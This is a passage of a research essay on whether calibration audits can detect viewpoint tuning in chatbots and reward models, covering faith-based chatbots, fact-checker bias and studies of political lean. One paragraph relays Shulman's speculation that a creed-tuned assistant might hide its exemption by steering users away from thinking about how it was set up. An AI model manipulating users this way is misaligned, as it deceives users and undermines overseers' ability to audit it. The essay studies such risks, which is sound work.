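Many questions people ask, such as "Does immigration harm the country?", combine several kinds of claim. Suppose a country admits 100,000 foreign workers, and a chatbot gives a 40% probability that pay will fall for the lowest-paid native workers, 70% that the public finances will gain overall, and 95% that the newcomers will earn more than they did at home. Researchers could eventually check all three predictions using statistics and later studies, though they would face the usual difficulty of establishing causes.

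Even with these verdicts, someone would still have to decide whether the newcomers' gains count, and how a loss to a poor worker compares with a gain to the treasury, before concluding whether the country was harmed. A person might also regard rapid cultural change as a harm in itself, or as a benefit. For simplicity, we can assume that a chatbot multiplies the probability of each effect by a weight and adds up the results.

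| Effect | Probability | Weights after tuning by opponents | Weights after tuning by supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay fell for the lowest-paid natives | 40% | −10 | −3 |
| The public finances gained | 70% | +2 | +2 |
| The newcomers earned more | 95% | 0 | +5 |
| Weighted total | | −2.6 | +4.95 |

After tuning, one copy of the chatbot answers that immigration harms the country, and the other answers that it helps. Both still assign a probability of 40% to the claim that pay fell, and 70% and 95% to the other two claims. If pay did not fall and the other two claims proved true, both copies have a Brier score of 0.08, the same as the untuned checkpoint. An auditor who checked only calibration would therefore miss the tuning, even if it had raised the share of answers saying that immigration harms the country from 40% to 99%.

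The audit cannot judge the weights in the table, which is a failure for someone who wanted a detector of viewpoint tuning. The user asked a mixed question and received a verdict, and may not notice that half of it came from somebody else's priorities. But the norm Barnes proposed was attractive because people could accept it without first agreeing about values. To object to the weights, an auditor would need to know the correct ones, and would then be enforcing a viewpoint. It seems fairer to call this the proper limit of the method, provided that whoever publishes the result describes it accurately. An audit can show that a chatbot's factual claims about immigration are well calibrated, but that is no evidence that the chatbot is neutral about immigration.

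Separating the questions that can be checked against evidence from those that can't also involves choices. An auditor who asks about immigration's effect on wages and tax but omits rents, or the businesses immigrants start, has narrowed what can count as harm or benefit. People from both sides would have to propose the factual questions.

The limit may matter less than the example suggests, because arguments about values usually include factual claims. Shulman cites the debate over women's entry into the professions. Opponents argued that admitting women would be bad because women did not want to enter, which didn't explain why a bar was needed. They also made false predictions about how society would suffer. A model that learns a side's whole case may learn claims like these, and an auditor can check them against evidence.

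### Chatbots built for a faith

Religious groups have openly built chatbots for their own believers, so there is a public record of their methods. The clearest case of preference training is Fanar, an Arabic language model from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *Fanar* (2025) presents the first version, which Qatar's communications ministry sponsored. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, a 27-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 3 and tuned with DPO on about 280,000 preference pairs.

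Some of those pairs were meant to teach cultural alignment. The team sorted answers that users had flagged by theme, such as family values, religious traditions and political sensitivities. For each theme, language models then wrote culturally aligned answers and deliberately misaligned ones. A committee of AI judges scored these answers, and the team kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point. The misaligned answer became the rejected one in training, and DPO treats it the same way whether it is false or merely disrespectful.

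Models with similar knowledge of a religion can differ in how well they align with its culture. On the institute's own test of Arabic cultural alignment, the new Fanar scored 4.32, the highest of the models compared, while Google's own tuned version of Gemma 3 scored 3.34. On multiple-choice questions about Islamic culture, which have an answer key, the two were close, at 85.4% and 83.4%. Jais 2, a larger Arabic model, scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 89.0%, but only 3.30 on cultural alignment. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because Fanar also had extra pretraining and the finished model is an average of three checkpoints. They do suggest that an auditor should not substitute one kind of score for the other.

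In the same project, the team looked for factual questions on which an intermediate version of Fanar made up all or part of its answer. They retrained the model to reply with something like "I don't know" when the whole answer was made up, and rewrote partly made-up answers to include a caution directing users to reliable sources. This pushes the model towards the evidence, but only in crude steps, from a plain answer to a cautious one to none. A single developer can therefore tune a model towards a viewpoint on some questions and towards accuracy on others.

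For questions about Islam, the institute relies less on what the model has learned. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a suitable tool. If a user requests a Quranic verse, the system returns the stored text word for word. Inheritance questions go to a calculator that applies Sunni rules and shows the competing divisions side by side where the schools of law disagree. A claim such as "Islamic law gives the grandfather this share" may therefore be impossible to judge true or false unless the question names a school.

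The system's tests include 1,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance and 3,810 open questions with one reference answer each. If the model also stated probabilities for its answers, an auditor could measure its calibration on either set. Another test measures how well answers agree with 406 items reflecting consensus Islamic ethics. An auditor could measure calibration there too, but the result would show how well the model predicts that consensus, not whether the consensus is morally right.

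Magisterium AI, a Catholic service, gets its viewpoint from retrieval and instructions. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes it, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?* that the objective is fidelity to the Church's teaching. The service began with about 600 documents, such as the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. Users soon asked what the Church would say about their own lives, so Longbeard added papal homilies and addresses, in which popes had applied doctrine to ordinary situations. In a December 2025 lecture, Sanders said the collection had more than 29,000 documents and that the service cites them in its answers. ThePrint gives a later figure of more than 32,000 and describes the tool as "trained" on them, but Sanders says it looks them up.

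Longbeard tried fine-tuning but gave it up because the results did not hold for unusual questions. It has changed the underlying model several times, using OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models before settling on an open one. The service's calibration on factual matters probably depends a good deal on the underlying model, so an audit could go out of date with the next switch. An auditor with access could easily find out what the Catholic material adds by putting the same questions to the underlying model without it.

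The company is also training its own small model, Ephrem, from scratch and plans to launch it in 2027. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the second version scored 50% better than its nearest competitor on Longbeard's own fidelity benchmarks. He wants Ephrem to act as a filter that passes hard questions to a large commercial model, compares the reply with Catholic sources and flags any conflict, telling the user what the world says and what the Church teaches. If Ephrem keeps the two apart, a user can see which is which, and each can be checked against its own answer key.

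Other projects rely entirely or almost entirely on instructions. TrueCatholic AI's *Unapologetically Catholic* describes a written charter that its makers can move from one company's model to another's. Religious thinkers also have some influence on general chatbots. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Anthropic met with some of them for help refining the constitution it uses to train Claude.

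### Fidelity to doctrine and calibration to evidence

Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, has built a test of fidelity in a broader sense. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions about health, money, relationships, faith and other parts of life to 20 leading models. About 43% of the questions were objective and had answer keys. AI judges playing Christian experts scored the answers to the rest. The researchers compared the results with those from a general version of the benchmark, which uses the same questions but a pluralistic standard.

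The average score fell from 78 under the general standard to 61 under the Christian one. It fell by 31 points for faith but only 5 for health. Skytland and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the judged answers, since scores on the objective questions remained high. Models can evidently answer factual questions about Christianity correctly and still not respond as a Christian adviser would.

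One of the questions comes from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. The typical chatbot answer presents forgiveness as a way to heal, and suggests journaling and a therapist. The answer that scores well under the Christian standard cites Ephesians, describes forgiveness as a reflection of God's grace, and suggests prayer and a pastor. Both say that forgiving can relieve the person who forgives, which is about the only claim in either answer that a psychologist could test. A church might want a chatbot that gives the second answer. Using the Christian judge as a reward model would move the chatbot from the first answer to the second, but, as in the immigration example, the probability it assigns to the claim about relief need not change.

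Fidelity can conflict with evidence where a doctrine makes claims about the observable world. Some churches teach that the Earth is a few thousand years old. A chatbot built for such a church could give 95% to "our church teaches that the Earth is young" and be both faithful and well calibrated. If it gives 95% to "the Earth is young", it is still faithful, but geological evidence shows that the claim is false. A benchmark that rewards agreement with the church's position might give both answers the same mark. Auditors therefore have to word questions so that each answer is clearly about either the church's teaching or the Earth's age, and report the two scores separately.

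### Sacred topics and ordinary reasoning

Shulman worries that people will want products that blur this line. They might accept an assistant that treated their creed as known in advance and helped them hold on to it, though few would buy a service that promised to lie to them in support of their religion or party. Even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, or "truth". The assistant would need what Shulman calls a "contorted epistemology" to explain why it reasons differently about sacred topics than about whether a program will run or a tap will turn on. He suggests that it might begin to hide this by steering users away from thinking about how it was set up.

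AI could also make up for a shortage of advocates. Hardly any scientists will defend a young Earth, so polished arguments for it are scarce, but a language model can write as many as anyone wants. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken users' faith while others strengthen it, and choosing the ones that strengthen it for the country and for themselves. Still, his best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding and that people will largely converge on the truth about empirical questions.

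An audit could detect this kind of exemption by scoring topics separately. Suppose a chatbot has a calibration error of 3 points on 500 everyday questions and 40 points on 50 factual questions that touch on its creed. The error across all 550 questions would be at most 6.4 points, which might look acceptable, but the separate figures would make the exemption obvious. The creed questions must still have answers that can be checked against evidence, such as the age of the Earth or the date of a manuscript.

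Believers can reply that a standard which admits only public evidence is itself a viewpoint. Skytland and colleagues make a version of this argument about AI models in general. They say models default to "Procedural Secularism", which avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy first and uses the language of therapy or consensus. They consider this an unacknowledged worldview and say repeated exposure to it shapes users much as religious instruction does. TrueCatholic AI's makers similarly object to chatbots that answer a question about the Eucharist with a neutral survey of religions, which they see as at best a missed opportunity.

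The argument counts against a popular idea of neutrality, that an assistant should report what different groups say instead of answering directly. In the optimistic scenario of *Risks from AI persuasion*, certified assistants tend to do this, and most people are fairly happy with it. But a Catholic who asked whether Christ is present in the bread could reasonably feel that the assistant had changed the subject, even if every sentence in its report were true and well calibrated. A calibration audit would favour this habit if it encouraged developers to stay with claims that can be checked against an answer key.

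But that doesn't make the verdicts on checkable claims secular opinions. A bishop and an atheist can use the same census, and many Christians accept the standard age of the Earth. The reply is strongest where believers count revelation as evidence about events that historians also study, such as a miracle. The two sides then disagree about what belongs in the answer key, and an auditor can't resolve that by collecting more questions. It makes sense to leave those claims out and say so.

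### Who marks the answers

Even for ordinary political claims, the answer key needs checking before anyone uses it to test a model. Fact-checkers are an obvious source of verdicts, but they look for prominent, doubtful claims rather than taking a random sample. This selection can make an unbiased model look biased.

A calibrated model can look partisan if fact-checkers choose each party's claims differently. Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and a model that can't tell the true ones from the false gives every claim 80%. It is perfectly calibrated over all 2,000 claims. Fact-checkers then pick 100 Democratic claims at random and 100 Republican claims that look likely to be wrong, and half of the Republican claims turn out to be false. In this sample, the model's 80% is 30 points too high for the Republican claims and about right for the Democratic ones, so the model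 seems to favour Republicans. If the fact-checkers had searched the Democratic claims for errors instead, it would seem to favour Democrats. Training a reward model on a truthfulness dataset can introduce the same problem. An auditor can avoid it by drawing claims at random from a fixed source, such as each party's speeches over a year, before anyone knows the verdicts.

Fact-checkers also disagree. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two seldom examined the same statement, and when they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. Many contested claims fall in the middle, and an auditor has to convert ratings such as "half true" into numbers to calculate a Brier score.

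Disagreement between fact-checkers limits what an audit can detect. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to a set of claims, and two fact-checkers disagree about 10% of them. One might find 80% of the claims true and the other 70%, so the model would look calibrated by the first fact-checker's verdicts and overconfident by the second's. Even close agreement would not rule out bias, since two mainstream newsrooms could lean the same way. A more convincing design would have conservative and progressive fact-checkers mark the same claims separately, without knowing who made them. If the model looked overconfident about one party's claims by both sets of verdicts, the fact-checkers' politics would be unlikely to explain the result. Shulman would go further and let rival factions train their own models.

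Expert opinion can also shift after the key is written, as it did over the origin of COVID-19. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped that May. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed, mostly with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA moved to the view that a laboratory-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak.

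An auditor using an answer key from 2020 would probably have marked "the virus came from a laboratory" as false. A model that gave the claim a 2% probability would have scored almost perfectly, and one that gave it 30% would have had a worse Brier score of 0.09. If the auditor had marked the claim true, the scores would have been 0.96 and 0.49. Both answers are premature, and marking the claim false gives the better score to a model that was more certain than the evidence justified. It is better to mark the claim as unresolved and leave it out of the score.

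Some questions about the subject can still be checked. The auditor can ask what the CIA concluded and with what confidence, which is a recorded fact, or ask for a forecast of whether the World Health Organization's advisers will change their assessment by a given date. A model tuned to one side of the dispute might misjudge either. Answer keys should also carry a date, and someone should recheck a sample of old verdicts to see how many have changed.

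For other causal claims, some studies provide more reliable answer keys than others. Shulman says that perhaps half of the findings in prestigious journals hold up when researchers repeat the work. Findings from Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone has seen the results, appear to hold up much more often. An auditor could give priority to these findings, though there may be few on any one political dispute.

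Philosophical claims have no equivalent check against evidence. A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* argued that the gap Barnes described between training a model to persuade and training it to explain correctly is probably widest in philosophy, because "we have little idea" what would make a philosophical explanation correct. The objection applies equally to theology and to the weights in the immigration example.

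Shulman is more hopeful. He would look for rules of reasoning that give good results on questions with known answers. One such rule is to ask whether one would reach the same conclusion if the interested parties swapped places. The rules could be tested on hard cases from the past, such as whether an AI with only the data of 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. People might then reasonably trust them on questions that nobody can check. An auditor could use them to check whether a model reasons about God as carefully as it does about physics. The auditor still could not tell whether a model that gives God's existence a 70% probability is calibrated, because there is no list of settled philosophical claims to score its probabilities against.

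## Political lean in reward models, and whether lean is error

Some researchers have looked for partisanship in reward models without using an answer key. They have the model score a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and repeat this across many topics to see which side usually scores higher. This measures political lean, a systematic tendency to score or express one side's positions more favourably than the other's. Most studies have found a lean to the left. The scores alone do not show that the models are wrong about politics or that the left is right about it.

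### Scoring matched statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, which they named TwinViews-13k. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs, with instructions to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning statement is that employers should decide whether to offer it.

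Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found that each one took the intended political position. They also had a small language model label every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% chance of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements made a conservative point in liberal language, such as one that defended school choice by appealing to parents' values and preferences.

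The team then scored the pairs with three open reward models that other groups had trained on ordinary preference data: one from the RAFT project, one from OpenAssistant, and UltraRM. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. To compare models with different score scales, the researchers divided the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, the larger models leaned further left, and UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, leaned furthest. But the three models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

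### Reward models trained only on facts

Preference data reward several qualities at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, and any of them could be the source of the lean. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models without preference data, only to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained models with public training data.

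The facts came from four datasets. FEVER has claims about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, SciQ has science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth set, which has about 4,000 simple statements, some true (the British Museum is in London) and some false (the Danube is Africa's longest river). The researchers searched all four for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political items. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others. The largest group removed from SciQ was 35 items about climate change.

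The team trained each size of Pythia on each dataset five times, using a different split of the data each time. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward models gave left-leaning TwinViews statements higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left here too. All sizes shared the same training data this time, but the team adjusted every weight in the smallest model and only a small set of added weights in the two larger ones.

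A regression then estimated the lean on each topic. The table shows how many points higher left-leaning statements scored, combining the overall lean with the adjustment for the topic. A negative number means right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
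| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

If a reward model scores the left-leaning statement in a pair 1.37 higher than the other, it predicts that about 80% of raters would choose the left-leaning one. The topic adjustments have standard errors of about 0.2 in the first column and 0.02 in the second, so the preference-trained models were close to even on taxation. Reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, so comparing topics within a column is safer than comparing the columns.

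Fulay and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. What counts as political changes over time, and their definition is mostly American. The reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of the difference between truth and falsehood. A language model wrote the political statements, which may reflect its biases. The researchers ruled out some causes of the lean but did not find what causes it.

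### What later studies found

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a less simple pattern by comparing seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Two of the seven, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, had also appeared in the TwinViews experiment. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100 and measured how far these were from the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people with low incomes and people who named their party as "Other", and further from people with more extreme ideologies.

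The two findings are compatible because they come from different measures. TwinViews shows which of two opposed statements a reward model scores higher. Elle's measure compares whole distributions, so a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will resemble a group whose members disagree with each other, even if it slightly favours one side. "Left-leaning" therefore only partly describes these models.

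Christian and colleagues based their finding about "Freedom" and "Love" on one question and one pair of models, so they then tested for broader inherited values across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They ranked words from a psychological dictionary that separates agency (success, skill, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before anyone had trained them on preferences.

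In the team's own training runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs, the number of pairs mattered much more than their source. About 100,000 pairs offset most of the gap between Llama and Gemma in those runs, but the gap can persist with more data. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that group's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

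Christian and colleagues note that the TwinViews study left the source of political lean open, and they identify pretraining as the source of bias in reward models. Their evidence for inherited values is strong, but they did not measure party lean, and the values they did measure don't correspond neatly to parties. Psychologists often associate care and fairness with liberals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with conservatives. Both model families in the study showed a mixture of the two. The Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

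### From a left lean to miscalibration

UltraRM's scores predict raters' choices, not how likely statements are to be true, so higher scores for left-leaning statements wouldn't by themselves show that it is miscalibrated in the left's favour. If most raters would choose the statement in favour of mandatory family leave, scoring it higher is good rater calibration. It is more reasonable to treat the Pythia models' scores as estimates of how likely statements are to be true, since their training rewarded true statements.

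The statements also have to be capable of being true or false. Most TwinViews statements are about what the government or other people should do. Only one of nine sample pairs printed in the paper, on clean energy, contains two claims that evidence could roughly test. The left-leaning claim is that investment will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning claim is that subsidies distort the market and waste public money. These claims don't contradict each other. A subsidy can create jobs and distort a market, so a well-calibrated model could give each effect a probability of 80%.

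Finally, the evidence must support both sides equally well, or a calibrated model would have reason to score one side higher. TwinViews matches statements by topic, style and length, but not by evidence, and the arguments are not always equally good. In the sample pair on public transport, the left-leaning statement offers two benefits, less congestion and less pollution. Its twin says that investment should be minimal and people should rely on private vehicles, but gives no reason. A rater with no political lean might prefer the left-leaning statement because it gives reasons.

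A researcher could meet these conditions by collecting factual claims that help each side, with the same share of each side's claims being true. If a model then gave one side's claims higher probabilities on average, that would be an error. TwinViews can show which positions a reward model will encourage, but it can't show that the model is wrong about anything.

### From training on truth to a truth that leans left

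The Pythia results could support the opposite conclusion. These reward models learned only to tell non-political facts from falsehoods, yet they scored left-leaning statements higher. Perhaps those statements resemble facts because they are better founded. A policy can't be true or false the way a factual claim can, but known facts might still support one side's policies more often.

The pattern across topics doesn't fit this explanation well. One would most expect facts to favour the left on climate change, because the scientific consensus is strong and much of the opposition to it comes from the right. Yet the fact-trained models leaned only slightly on that topic. They leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty. If the scores reflected what is true, the facts would have to favour both unions and the death penalty, but both disputes turn largely on values.

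Writing style could also explain the lean. Many of the false statements in FEVER are sweeping or negative, for example that Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports. A reward model that learned to score such wording lower would also give lower scores to political statements that shared it, whichever side they came from. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that counts words and phrases of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier showed a lean similar to that of the Pythia models, so style is probably the best explanation there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean was not clearly related to that of the Pythia models.

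That result makes simple wording an unlikely cause on those three datasets, but a phrase counter can't detect subtler cues such as how cautious a whole sentence sounds. *One Bias After Another* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward-model biases that rest on simple correlations from those entangled with context, which are much harder to remove.

The political statements themselves could also matter. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and if it wrote more persuasive left-leaning ones, many reward models would score those higher. The labelling test gives some reason to suspect this, since the conservative statements were harder to recognise as conservative. Statements written by committed people on each side would be a better test.

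The models may also have learned to associate accuracy with left-leaning language in pretraining. Textbooks and encyclopedias contain many true statements, and their vocabulary may be closer to the left's. Training a model to score true statements higher could then raise its scores for anything that sounds like a textbook. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not take part in the study, gave a similar explanation in MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*. Kim said language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can bring out unintended biases elsewhere.

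In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 175,000 documents from the Pile, the collection used to pretrain the Pythia models. Their classifier labelled 4.5% of them left-leaning and 1.8% right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets they studied. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier more often mistook left-leaning documents for neutral ones.

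Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in each dataset with those of the models trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The largest Pythia model leaned slightly towards restricting migration, whereas the fact-trained Pythia reward models scored left-leaning statements on immigration higher than right-leaning ones. Pretraining could plausibly explain the TwinViews results, but nobody has confirmed this.

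An experiment gives better evidence that training text can cause a lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of the Qwen3-8B model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. The copies then debated simulated users. The copy trained on Wikipedia adopted left-wing users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions, while the copy trained on Grokipedia showed a difference of 1.2 points in the other direction. The experiment tested chatbots, not reward models, and it doesn't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

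Larger models know more, but they are also better at learning associations that have nothing to do with truth, so the effect of size doesn't clearly favour the truth explanation. *Large Means Left (2025)* also found that the left lean of chatbots grew with their number of parameters. But when Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" tended to grow with size too, and neither word is the correct answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

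As a control, researchers could train the same Pythia models on the same statements with true and false labels assigned at random. If the reward models still leaned left, learning the truth could not be the cause. If the lean disappeared, the cause would be something that separates the true statements from the false ones in those datasets, which could be truth itself or a style that goes with it.

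### The inevitability argument

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that we should want a left lean. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff thinks a harmless and honest model has to lean left.

The argument from harmlessness is that developers train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and discrimination, and that these rules rest on avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which progressives emphasise. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. The argument from honesty is that a truthful model follows the best evidence and expert consensus. People on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, so a model that corrects these claims will look partisan. Hagendorff cites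 the TwinViews study as support.

Hagendorff also cites research finding that liberals score higher on average in openness and reflective thinking, and that countries with left-led governments tend to have lower inequality and better public health. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself. A model that gave fringe claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less honest.

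The last point is right, and it matters for audit design. If a party adopts a false claim, an accurate model will disagree with that party, and a model with no lean on the question will be wrong. But this applies to each claim separately, and to every party. In the fictional state that raised its minimum wage, teenage employment fell, and an honest model has to report this even though opponents of the increase will quote it. Climate and vaccines are only two topics, and Hagendorff would need a fair sample of disputed claims from both sides to show that honesty produces a left lean overall.

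The TwinViews study can't fill that gap. Hagendorff suggests that training for truth increases the lean because accepting the scientific consensus on issues such as climate matches the liberal position. However, the TwinViews researchers had removed the climate items they found, and the fact-trained models leaned about as much on climate as they did on average.

The argument from harmlessness shows that developers have chosen certain values, but not that they had to. A developer could add loyalty and respect for tradition to the guidelines, as some churches would like. Even the aim of avoiding harm does not settle which statement a model should favour. In one TwinViews pair, the left-leaning statement defends a woman's right to choose and the right-leaning one describes abortion as taking a human life. People on both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about who can be harmed. A model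 that favours the left-leaning statement reflects a position on that question that does not follow from the instruction to be harmless.

The averages about people and governments are even weaker support. Even if liberals are more reflective on average, a particular conservative claim about tax or crime may be true. When left-led governments have healthier populations, it is still hard to work out what caused what.

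"Inevitable" is also a strong claim, and some aligned models seem not to fit it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) prompted the pretrained and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 84 unfinished sentences, such as one about what abortion access in America should be. The pretrained model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. The aligned model listed arguments or described the subject, and Tam found its answers neutral throughout. After alignment, the model still had an internal signal that separates Republican from Democratic text, but the signal varied far less from prompt to prompt.

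Tam suspects that earlier studies found a left lean partly because they made models agree or disagree with fixed statements. TwinViews has a similar limitation, since it gives a reward model two opposed statements to score but no balanced answer. The reward model might have scored a balanced answer above both.

Other results also suggest that the lean depends on the test. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave politically opposite responses to two surveys' statements about government assistance because the statements framed the issue differently. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on Swiss referendum proposals. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

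Developers can also reduce the lean people see. Harrison (2025) describes work by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues, in which users perceived a left slant in popular chatbots, but a small change to the prompt made many of the chatbots more neutral. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* instead uses an AI judge to compare a model's treatment of matched left-wing and right-wing topics. Hagendorff could reply that a more balanced model may be less honest. That would be true if the balance extended to settled facts, which an accuracy test could detect.

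Hagendorff's account of where the lean comes from is also uncertain. Hagendorff says that pretrained models don't necessarily lean and that later training appears to introduce the bias, citing David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which found pretrained models near the centre. But in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), pretrained models' policy recommendations already leaned left, though generally less than chatbots' did. Ceron and colleagues also found the same direction of lean before and after tuning in the one model family where they could compare the two. If some of the lean comes before any training in harmlessness or honesty, those aims can't explain all of it.

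### Telling lean from error

Suppose an auditor collects 200 factual claims about immigration, wages and crime, 100 that would help the left's case if true and 100 that would help the right's. One chatbot gives the left's claims an average probability of 70% and the right's 50%. A second gives both sides' claims an average of 60%. The first has a lean of 20 points and the second has none, but the auditor can't tell which is more accurate without knowing which claims are true.

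| | If 70 of the left's claims and 50 of the right's are true | If 60 of each side's claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives 70% and 50% | Right on average for both sides | 10 points too high for the left, 10 too low for the right |
| Chatbot that gives 60% and 60% | 10 points too low for the left, 10 too high for the right | Right on average for both sides |

Calibration requires more than matching the averages, but matching them is enough to separate lean from error. The first chatbot's lean is the same in both columns, so we need the answer key to tell whether the evidence justifies it. The test also works in both political directions. A chatbot that leans right passes if the evidence also leans right, and even a chatbot built to look neutral fails if the facts in the sample favour one side.

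The same approach could work for reward models trained on facts. An auditor could pair true political statements with false ones and convert each score gap into the probability that the model assigns to the true statement. The political items that Fulay and colleagues removed from training might serve as a small first test set. Suppose the model assigned an average probability of 80% to true statements that helped the left but 60% to those that helped the right, on questions of similar difficulty. That would be good evidence of partisan error, which the TwinViews scores cannot provide.

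For a preference-trained model such as UltraRM, the converted probabilities would still predict raters' preferences, so a mismatch with the facts would show what the model rewards, not what it believes. An auditor would have to train a chatbot with the reward model and compare the probabilities the chatbot gives before and after training to learn whether the reward distorts its factual beliefs.

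## What viewpoint tuning does to factual accuracy

A calibration audit can detect viewpoint tuning only if the tuning changes a model's answers to factual questions. It did not in the made-up immigration example, but real tuning might. Researchers have deliberately shifted models' political positions and measured the result. The evidence about how such tuning affects factual answers is less direct, and much of it comes from work on persuasion, role-playing and state propaganda.

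### Tuning models to the left and right

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO to tune two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to the left and to the right. The training prompts asked whether the model agreed with each of 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences from English-language election manifestos in seven countries. To tune a model to the left, the researchers marked agreement as the chosen answer for left-leaning sentences and disagreement for right-leaning ones. To tune it to the right, they swapped the labels. Each dataset rewarded agreement and disagreement equally often, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

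The test used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. Each statement appeared in 72 wordings and five languages, and a model answered each wording 30 times. On most of the eight policy issues, the tuned models moved in the intended direction. Tuning to the right had a much stronger effect than tuning to the left, which the researchers attribute to the models having started on the left. The paper charts the shifts issue by issue and gives no single figure for their size. Although all the training sentences were in English, the answers in French, German, Italian and Spanish moved almost uniformly with the English ones.

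The new positions carried over less fully to other kinds of task. When the researchers asked for short opinion pieces on topics such as privatisation, nearly all the versions still leaned left, although those tuned to the right did so the least. A second set of training sentences, chosen with a broader left–right index, produced smaller shifts in the main test. The researchers suspect that too many of those sentences were on topics outside the test. If so, tuning on some political topics has only a limited effect on others, and its effect on plain facts could be smaller still. But manifestos also make factual claims, so a model rewarded for agreeing that crime has risen under the present government is learning an answer to a factual question.

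Weeber and colleagues tested only the tuned models' opinions, not their factual accuracy, and say they did not check other abilities. One sign of side effects was a drop in the share of usable answers, for example from 98% to 87% in French, although the 98% figure covers a larger set of models. An auditor who found that a tuned model had become less accurate would therefore have to rule out general damage from the training before blaming the political viewpoint.

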